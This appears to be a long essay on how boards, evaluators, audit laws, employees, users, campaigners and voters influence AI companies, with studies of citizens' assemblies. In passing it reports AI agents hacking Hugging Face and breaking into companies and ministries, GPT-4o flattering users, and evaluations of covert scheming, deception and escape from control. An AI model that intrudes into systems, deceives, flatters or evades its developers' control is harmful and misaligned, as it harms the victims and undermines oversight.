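Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, is the only one of the three bodies that takes cases from the public. After exhausting Meta's own process, users can appeal to the Board if Meta has removed their post on Facebook or Instagram or refused to remove someone else's. The Board takes only a tiny share of the appeals. Its members include former judges, journalists and human rights experts.

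The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts are binding on Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations but can reject them. In 2023, the Board ruled that Meta must take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta did so. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but Meta declined.

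In December 2025 the Board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. This is a respectable record for advice, but the percentage counts small recommendations, such as translating a rule into another language, the same as large ones, such as changing how Meta treats heads of government. The Board also has little influence over decisions that Meta doesn't bring to it. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for making the changes hastily.

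Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take this money back if it dislikes a ruling, which gives the members some protection, but it could decline to add more when the money runs out.

The Board does not decide whether Meta may release an AI model, and its process would suit that decision badly because it reviews cases after the event. Meta can restore or delete a post after a review, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. An appeals board could work better for reversible decisions about AI, such as a developer's refusal to give a hospital access to a restricted model.

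### Facebook's user votes

Before Facebook (now Meta) had an Oversight Board, it let users vote on the site's rules. Under a 2009 policy, a proposed change that drew more than 7,000 comments went to a vote. The result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

| Vote | Votes cast | Approximate turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 666,000 | 0.3% | 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
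| June 2012 | 343,000 | 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 669,000 | 0.07% | 88% against the changes | Adopted them |

In December 2012, Facebook users voted on proposed changes that included abolishing these user votes. Facebook had about a billion users by then, so a binding result required some 300 million votes, more than twice the number cast in that year's US presidential election. Fewer than 700,000 people voted. Facebook could accurately cite the low turnout, and it replaced the votes with other ways of giving feedback.

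Under the turnout rule, not voting helped the company more than voting for its proposal did. Suppose 25% of users oppose a change and 10% support it. If they all vote, turnout is 35% and the change fails. If the supporters don't vote, turnout is 25%, the result is only advisory, and the company can go ahead. Users who didn't vote because they hadn't heard of the vote or didn't care helped the company in the same way.

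Some threshold was reasonable, since a few hundred thousand people who sign up for a vote may have little in common with everyone else. But Facebook could be almost certain that 30% of a billion people would not vote on a question about legal documents, and turnout in its 2009 vote had already fallen far short of that share. A company's promise to be bound by a vote is worth checking against the turnout in similar votes. A company worried about an unrepresentative turnout could instead put the question to a panel selected by lot and promise to follow its decision.

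### The evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to his company, and Altman matched the pledge within hours, as Landemore and Tang recount. Until then, evaluators from outside had usually tested a finished model or reviewed a report. An evaluator working inside the company could see how staff reached their conclusions and might find problems the staff had missed.

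The White House accord followed on 29 September. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* lists the companies that promised to "self-police" as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is less demanding than the pledges, because a company could do it without giving anyone outside the access an employee has.

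Anthropic put much of its pledge into practice in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

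Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It is developing three tiers, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. These terms may have been hard to get. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

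### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators, and each has a specific subject.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Debugging and monitoring training by examining models' internal workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
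| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December |

OpenAI presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House accord. They may well satisfy the accord, but they don't satisfy Altman's pledge. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Evaluators have no access to the company's internal Slack messages, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

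Conversations with OpenAI staff are also restricted. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They also can't publish what they learn from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The publication rule could prevent evaluators from reporting gossip as fact. But the requirement to involve OpenAI alerts the company when an employee wants to talk, which may discourage employees from sharing embarrassing information.

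Fear of dismissal may add to this. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired wrote to the Foundation's safety committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three believed their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, later called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing.

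OpenAI responds that the industry has no standards yet for evaluations of this kind, and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

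Readers of these reports will therefore know more about what is missing than readers of most company safety documents do. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models can be more capable than any on sale, and they can do damage before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a more serious gap than the lack of Slack access. Good research on deceptive models is valuable, but the public can't learn from it whether OpenAI kept its promises.

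### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Pledges like these depend on the companies' goodwill. Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028, which would give outside checks a legal basis. Until then, most outside checks on these companies will remain voluntary. California has chosen to create a register of auditors. A register can help developers find qualified auditors and let the public see who is qualified, but a developer that may pick anyone on the register can still pick the auditor it expects to be most lenient.

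Financial auditors have the same problem, since the companies they audit choose and pay them. A regulator could assign AI auditors instead, or require companies to change them every few years. It could also pay auditors from a fee charged to all developers, so that no auditor would lose income by delivering an unwelcome report.

The effect of an audit law also depends on the document the auditor checks. *Not For Private Gain* reports that OpenAI published a second, weaker safety framework in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The older Preparedness Framework provides for outside parties to test models and safeguards, whereas the newer one states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". An auditor could therefore find that OpenAI had fully complied with the newer document even if it had not involved any outsiders.

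### Checking a rule and choosing it

Even an independent auditor with full access usually checks whether a company kept within its limits, not whether the limits were right. The evaluators at OpenAI can find out whether models try to subvert their safeguards. If they conclude that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping the company's control in the next year, they can publish that estimate once OpenAI has released the model. But their agreements give neither them nor the rest of the public a say in whether that risk is acceptable.

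This criticism is correct, though incomplete, and most evaluators would probably agree with it. Transluce writes that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of accountability and oversight.

A public decision about risk has little effect unless someone can check whether companies obey it. Suppose a legislature, on the advice of a citizens' assembly, limits the risk from any one developer's models to 100 expected deaths a year. Each developer would calculate its own risk and would have a strong incentive to arrive at a figure just under the limit. Without evaluators who can see the test results and training data, nobody could tell whether that figure was honest or too optimistic.

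In a hypothetical case, a developer gains $5 million by breaking a rule, and the fine is $20 million. Breaking the rule is profitable on average unless the chance of detection exceeds 25%. If better access for evaluators raised that chance from 10% to 50%, the developer would do better to obey. But better detection cannot make up for a fine that is smaller than the gain. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a developer that gains $5 million from a single violation would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

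The reply therefore justifies building up outside evaluation now, before governments have settled on a risk limit, because evaluators need time to learn the work, but not using evaluation in place of a limit. Companies may find it convenient to do that, since a favourable report from a respected nonprofit looks a lot like permission.

OpenAI already has one way for an evaluator's findings to inform a decision. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. But if the findings concern a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the public will not see them and so cannot judge whether the committee responded well. OpenAI could send the same report to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could keep it confidential, ask the committee to explain its response, and be accountable to voters for their own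 actions.

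## Pressure from employees, users, campaigners and voters

Uninvited campaigners pressed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to be tougher in negotiating the OpenAI Foundation's powers. People with no formal role can influence a company's decision by making it harder to carry out or more damaging to the company. Employees can resign, customers can cancel subscriptions, opponents can delay a deal in court, and voters can remove politicians who take the company's side. Bad publicity makes all of these more likely.

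Suppose a decision is worth $50 million to a company, and replacing a senior researcher costs $2 million. If 20 researchers resign in protest, replacing them costs $40 million and the company still comes out ahead. If 30 resign, it would have done better to give way. The company has to guess how many will resign before it decides, so an open letter matters partly as evidence of how many might leave.

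A company has the same reason to give in to customers who want a risky product as to employees who want a safer one, because the calculation is the same whether or not the objectors are right.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

A week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and soon had more than 1,200.

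The demand was modest. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. This wording let people who disagreed about nearly everything else sign the letter. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

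Employees have leverage because they are hard to replace and know what happens inside the company, but they have not always felt free to use it. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that they were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. In 2026, chief scientists were signing under their own names.

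But the 2026 letter contained no threat to resign, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Management's involvement makes the letter poor evidence that staff forced management to do anything.

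The companies' first responses committed them to little. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI agreed with the idea of potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

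On 12 September the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, and Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges on outside evaluators. The most concrete step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the most expensive stage of building a model and gives it its basic capabilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued.

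Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Amodei wants Congress to require some of these restraints. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which include a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Anthropic had called for a global pause mechanism on 4 June, before the letter existed. Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei attributed Anthropic's delay to stricter safety requirements. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, so it had enough money to get through a six-week delay.

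The letter most plausibly affected what the companies knew about each other. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because it would establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. If the race is a stag hunt, as Landemore and Tang believe, each developer would prefer to hold back if the others did too, and seeing a rival's chief scientist among the signatories might make it slightly more willing to do so.

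The signatories addressed their demand to the US government, which has done much less. Its AI dialogue with China could grow into the international effort they wanted, but the September White House accord covered only American companies.

### Nonprofit control of OpenAI

The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring is much better evidence that pressure changed a company's plans. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend money on health, education and science.

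Campaigners wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of the company. In April 2025 more than 50 California nonprofits and labour groups petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month, Not For Private Gain published an open letter asking him and his Delaware counterpart to stop the company's conversion. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI.

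These groups had very little power of their own, because attorneys general can sue a charity for abandoning its purpose but members of the public generally can't. The campaigners supplied legal arguments and publicity, while the threat of a lawsuit came from the two officials.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control, reversing the plan it had published five months earlier. Companies seldom name the people who changed their minds, but OpenAI said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

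The final terms of October 2025 gave the campaigners part of what they wanted. The OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company's board and safety decisions, and received about 26% of the business and a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. But OpenAI abolished the cap on investors' returns. Profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit, as Not For Private Gain had argued they should. If OpenAI becomes as valuable as its executives hope, those profits could be worth more than everything the Foundation received.

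Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, was also suing to block the conversion. In March 2025 a judge refused to stop it immediately but offered him an early trial. SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading a $40 billion funding round, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete the restructuring by the end of the year, so a long court battle with two states would have been extremely expensive. OpenAI therefore had far more to lose by ignoring the campaigners in April 2025 than it would have had a year earlier, even if their arguments were no better.

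### The return of GPT-4o

Users had their clearest success in August 2025, though it may have made some of them less safe. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users wanted GPT-4o back, and they complained and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Some had built their work around the model, while others preferred its warmth and compared losing it to losing a friend. About a day after the launch, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers.

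OpenAI had been trying to fix part of what these users missed. In April it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In OpenAI's tests at the launch of GPT-5, such answers fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. People in distress may like a model that agrees with everything, but they may also be the people it is most likely to harm. Later that August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which had run on GPT-4o. OpenAI denied responsibility.

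OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to simplify the menu, however, not as a safety measure. It wanted to offer one system that chose a suitable model for each question. The users therefore got back a model with a known safety problem, but they did not overturn a safety decision.

Lost subscriptions probably weren't OpenAI's only reason for restoring GPT-4o. The system that chose between models had broken down on launch day, which made GPT-5 look worse than it was, and bringing back the older model was an easy way to calm users. Users also had a fair complaint about the lack of notice. OpenAI could have addressed that complaint by keeping GPT-4o for a fixed period while adding safeguards for people who had come to depend on it.

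OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

### Marches in San Francisco and London

Most people who want AI development to slow down don't work for an AI developer, and cancelling a $20 subscription has little effect. Some have protested in the streets instead.

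| Date in 2026 | City | People | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | About 300 at the peak | Chief executives should publicly support a pause |
| March | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Each company should commit to pause if the others do |
| 11 July | San Francisco | About 400 | The same |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Dozens | A pause until there are stronger safeguards and international rules |
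| 21 November | London | Hundreds | A pause in the development of advanced AI |

These numbers are small for cities that regularly see much larger protests. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported in July that the companies had not directly responded to the San Francisco group. The group's website cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who replied "I think so" to a question about a collective pause. But he said this in January, before either of the group's marches that year.

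By the September march, the heads of the biggest companies had already endorsed a slower pace. The marchers appealed to people with more leverage than themselves. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that they urged employees to quit and called on the mayor to declare a local state of emergency. The resignation of one senior researcher would probably worry OpenAI more than another hundred protesters would.

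The London protesters marched for different reasons. In November, some told Yeni Şafak that they feared human extinction (*London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*). The February march had also drawn people worried about jobs, art and democracy, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Pull the Plug, which helped organise that march, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, so at least some campaigners see protest as a way to gain a formal role in those decisions.

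In early December a new American group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all development of the most advanced AI models. The campaign, costing at least $1 million, targets Congress and follows the example of the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which many of their candidates had attacked data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called it a major factor. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

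Nazzaro and Frazin describe the first question as being about data centres, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* and other reports say it covered AI too. Either way, the 56% doesn't measure how many people had the safety of models in mind. A survey of 1,000 adults in August, reported by its researchers in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), suggests that the share may have been small. Asked to explain their views on data centres, 28% of respondents raised the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

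The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographic traits. This fits the claim that the issue won votes, but some people may have adopted the view because a candidate they already liked held it. Voters also had many other reasons to vote against the Republicans. In the exit poll by CBS News (2026), the president's approval was 38%, and voters most often named the economy and the state of democracy as the most important issue.

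Local ballot results were clearer. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres that day and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a higher count of 46 out of 47 from the election website Ballotpedia, which covers ballots from the whole year.

Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens initiated more than half of the measures. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents packed public meetings until a developer withdrew its rezoning request for a $900 million data centre. They then petitioned to ban large data centres. According to an organiser quoted in Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, officials first told the residents that they needed 155 valid signatures, then that the town's charter required 212.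 The residents had 192. They collected 37 more in the final hours, and in November more than 76% of voters backed the ban.

Technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by roughly 100 to 1, according to an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance, and still lost nearly everywhere. Binding measures gave local voters power at the Empower level of the participation spectrum, but only over buildings. No AI company has offered the public that level of power over the release of a model. Several of the limits apply only to sites above 25 megawatts or last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval.

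### Congress after the vote

Some politicians had changed position before election day. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium.

In Congress, most of the bills under discussion also date from before the election.

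| Bill | Main provisions | What has happened since 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (June) | Incident reports, independent audits, and emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model | A Democratic co-author is rewriting it to cover AI that helps to build AI |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (September) | Changes to federal permits, and protection for electricity customers from data-centre costs | The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it |
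| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | No release of superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a federal safety agency exists | Its Senate sponsor, Bernie Sanders, called for treating AI development as a national emergency |

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports the provisions and the Senate vote. The bill that has moved furthest is about permits and electricity, which many voters had complained about. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety. Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, though the request is not legally binding.

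The Democrats can't pass much on their own. They have 56 Senate seats and most bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted, that would require 11 Republican senators and, with the Democrats holding at least 259 House seats, up to 31 Republican representatives. The Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and tax, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that there was still no consensus on what a final bill should contain.

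On 1 December, the day after Hickok and Rotenberg published their appeal for public hearings, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer, who had organised the closed forums of 2023, as their leader.

### Who has leverage and who lacks it

Some employees and members of the public can put more pressure on an AI company than others. A senior researcher has a great deal of leverage because rival companies would readily hire her. A junior colleague whose visa depends on the job risks far more by resigning, and his departure would hurt the company less. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after ChatGPT users complained, it did so for those who paid. Someone harmed by a model that other people use can't put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription.

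Schools, hospitals and public agencies are large customers, and they have the most leverage before they sign a contract. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, proposes that a public body first explain in plain language what data a system needs and who can suspend it. The people affected would then have time to object and would learn which of their concerns changed the contract. A large hospital network could also demand safety tests from the developer at this stage, which no individual patient could do.

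Some residents are better placed than others to block a permit for a nearby data centre. Capital B reports that companies are more likely to put data centres in communities of colour. Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, challenged the pollution from xAI's facility and the lack of public oversight, and their campaign helped to start the national movement. A developer that loses a vote in Ohio may build in another state instead, where the neighbours might have no right to put the question on a ballot.

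People outside the United States lack several of these routes, though Londoners can march to Google DeepMind's headquarters. A nurse in Nairobi can't vote in congressional elections, sign a petition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, or expect California's attorney general to act for her. If she pays for ChatGPT, her cancellation counts as much as an American's, but few people in poorer countries pay for it.

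Foreigners therefore depend mostly on their own governments. Australia opened an investigation after AI agents broke into companies and government ministries, the only official consequence that the Business Times article mentions. The European Union can set conditions for selling in its market, which no large developer wants to leave. Kenya could pass the same conditions into law, but a developer might find it cheaper to leave than to comply, unless Kenya's neighbours adopted them too.

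## Studies of whether participation changes decisions and trust

Companies and governments often do what outsiders ask for, but it is hard to tell whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic delayed a model after employees called for a way to slow down, and Taiwan passed a fraud law after an assembly discussed the subject, but both had other reasons to act. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in citizens' assemblies on climate and transport. They have also studied whether people trust a decision more when they, or others like them, took part in it.

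### How to attribute a decision

To show that participation changed a decision, a researcher needs four things:

- what the decision-maker intended to do beforehand
- what the participants asked for
- what the decision-maker did in the end
- a reason to think that the decision would otherwise have been different

Many studies use only the participants' requests and the final policy, and count how often the two match. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, calls this the congruency approach. It is popular because one person can do it with a set of documents, so many cases can be compared.

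Counting how many of an assembly's recommendations match government policy overstates the assembly's influence. Suppose an assembly makes 100 recommendations and the government adopts 60, but had already planned 45 of them. The government can announce that it adopted 60%, even though the assembly added at most 15 measures. Some of those 15 may also have come from a lobby group or a new minister.

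An assembly can also save a planned measure that a nervous government was about to drop. This is influence, but showing it takes separate evidence, such as a minister's note proposing to drop the measure.

*Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* offers a stricter test: whether the decision would have been made without the participation. It uses process tracing, in which researchers search drafts, minutes and interviews for evidence that would be likely under one explanation but unlikely under the others. The Bayesian version quantifies how strongly the evidence supports each explanation.

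For example, a researcher might start with a 30% probability that a clause in a law came from an assembly. She finds an internal memo that gives the assembly as the reason. If the chance of finding such a memo is 60% when the assembly was the cause and 10% when it wasn't, the probability rises to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 72%. A speech in which the minister thanks the assembly is much weaker evidence, because ministers tend to thank assemblies whatever they do with the advice. If the chance of such a speech is 90% when the assembly was the cause and 80% when it wasn't, the speech alone raises the probability from 30% to only about 33%.

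### The Brussels mobility panel

In autumn 2017, the parliament of the Brussels region invited 40 residents, chosen by lot, to spend four days discussing how they wanted to live and travel in 2030. They produced 74 proposals for the region's ten-year mobility plan. Vrydagh compared the proposals with the first version of the plan, which the regional government approved in April 2019, and found a match for 48 (65%).

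He then separated full matches from partial ones. For example, the plan mentioned the panel's proposal to replace parking spaces with trees but gave no target or means of achieving it, so he counted it as a partial match. Only 32 proposals were full matches. Finally, he checked what the governing coalition and the mobility minister's party had promised in 2014, three years before the panel met.

| Proposal | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted | Total |
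|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already promised | 20 | 6 | 5 | 31 |
| Added to an earlier promise | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| New | 7 | 6 | 17 | 30 |

In its plan, the government fully adopted about two-thirds of the proposals it had already promised, but fewer than a quarter of the new ones. It fully adopted only seven new proposals, 9% of the total.

Even the count of seven new ideas may be too high. Vrydagh interviewed seven people who had organised the panel or dealt with its results, and the policymakers among them could not remember learning any new ideas from it. Manifestos also don't show what civil servants already knew, so an idea that was new to the politicians may have been familiar to the transport department for years.

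In the interviews, officials also said that the panel gave them the confidence to continue with the plan and helped it through negotiations between ministers' offices, an influence that counting matches would have missed. The plan took a clear position against cars when the press was giving their supporters a lot of attention. One official called the panel a "godsend", and officials took its proposals as a sign that a silent majority agreed with them.

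Forty people can't establish what a majority thinks, since even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. But the officials' belief may have affected the decision even if it was unjustified. They also had some reason to exaggerate the panel's importance, because its support made their plan look popular.

### Disputed counts in Berlin and France

In December 2022 the Berlin Senate, the city's government, announced that it would adopt, in part or in full, 42 of the 47 recommendations of a citizens' assembly on climate. The figure comes from *Berlin Senate Adopts Most of the Recommendations of the Citizens’ Assembly* by RIFS, a research institute that had advised the assembly. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* applied a stricter test to the same assembly and found that only a small share of the proposals had influenced policy.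 Many had no effect because they overlapped with policies that Berlin already had or was planning.

Organisers could reduce this waste by telling members at the start what the government already plans to do. They could also bring policymakers into the discussion, though according to the paper this might compromise the assembly's independence.

The argument over France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate began with what President Emmanuel Macron had promised. The 150 members, chosen by lot, worked for nine months and voted for 149 measures. According to the broadcaster DW, Macron had promised to submit their proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, the record of a question in parliament, describes him as ready to open an unfiltered discussion of 146 of them. The IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention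 in France* describes a commitment to implement 146. The difference affects whether the promise was kept, because a government could discuss the measures without implementing them.

The counts of what happened next differ just as much.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French government, early 2021 | Proposals implemented or under way | 75 implemented, 71 under way |
| DW, early 2021 | Proposals in the climate bill | Fewer than half |
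| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | Recommendations implemented | 20% as proposed, 51% in modified form |

The government's figures, reported in Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*, add up to the 146 proposals that Macron had accepted. They include measures in the budget, the economic stimulus plan and decrees as well as about 40 in the climate bill, so they don't contradict DW's figure. But the government used the label "under way" generously. The campaign group Réseau Action Climat objected in *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* that the government counted 12 measures as partly or completely implemented although they were missing from the 2021 budget bill, where they belonged. The convention's members were also unimpressed, giving average marks of 3.4 out of 10 on housing and 3.7 on transport.

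Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) provide the independent count in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, and conclude that the convention had more impact than people generally assume. However, most of the measures they count were modified, so the total depends heavily on how much a measure can change before it stops being the citizens' own. They found that the government preferred incentives to regulation, and researchers might disagree about whether giving citizens a subsidy when they asked for a ban counts as a modification or a refusal.

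The study's best evidence of influence is that several recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the convention began, which makes it less likely that the government would have acted on them anyway. The government also responded more to detailed recommendations. That is a reason for any panel to be specific, though members may have given more detail about measures that were easy to carry out.

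### Reviews of many assemblies

Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, searched for academic work on how assemblies and similar panels affect policy, and found 131 publications in English from before 2019. Of these, 105 looked at whether policies matched the recommendations, 128 at whether anyone in politics or public debate had considered them, and only 16 at whether there were lasting changes in how governments make policy. Many publications looked at more than one of these questions. These counts don't measure how often assemblies succeeded.

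The cases in the review show why a match between recommendations and policy is weak evidence of influence. After a deliberative poll on energy in Canada, policy reflected the participants' recommendations, but a close study found that bargaining between politicians and interest groups had produced the decision. In Alberta, the press almost ignored a panel on energy and climate, yet the local council considered its report carefully. An Austrian panel got little press coverage and no parliamentary debate.

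More recent work is not much more encouraging. Climate.Table's *Climate Citizens' Councils* (2025) reports that 57 citizens' councils in Germany had only a marginal direct effect on laws and decisions. The climate movement that commissioned the study had set up a rival "Parliament of the People", so it had an interest in the result. LSE's *The impact of deliberative mini-publics* reviews 121 articles about climate and energy panels and identifies gaps in the research on justice and accountability.

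In Gdansk, Poland, neither the authorities nor the other interested parties wanted to monitor what happened to the recommendations of the city's citizens' assemblies, according to *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies*. Without monitoring, researchers have to reconstruct the history years later from documents and memory.

Pfeffer and Newig argue that researchers should pay more attention to how politicians use assemblies strategically, and that some of this use is welcome. The Brussels officials, who used a panel to defend a plan they believed in, are a good example. But citizens have this kind of influence only when they agree with somebody in power. A panel that wanted a developer to delay a model would not have it if everyone at the company wanted to release the model.

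### Trust and acceptance

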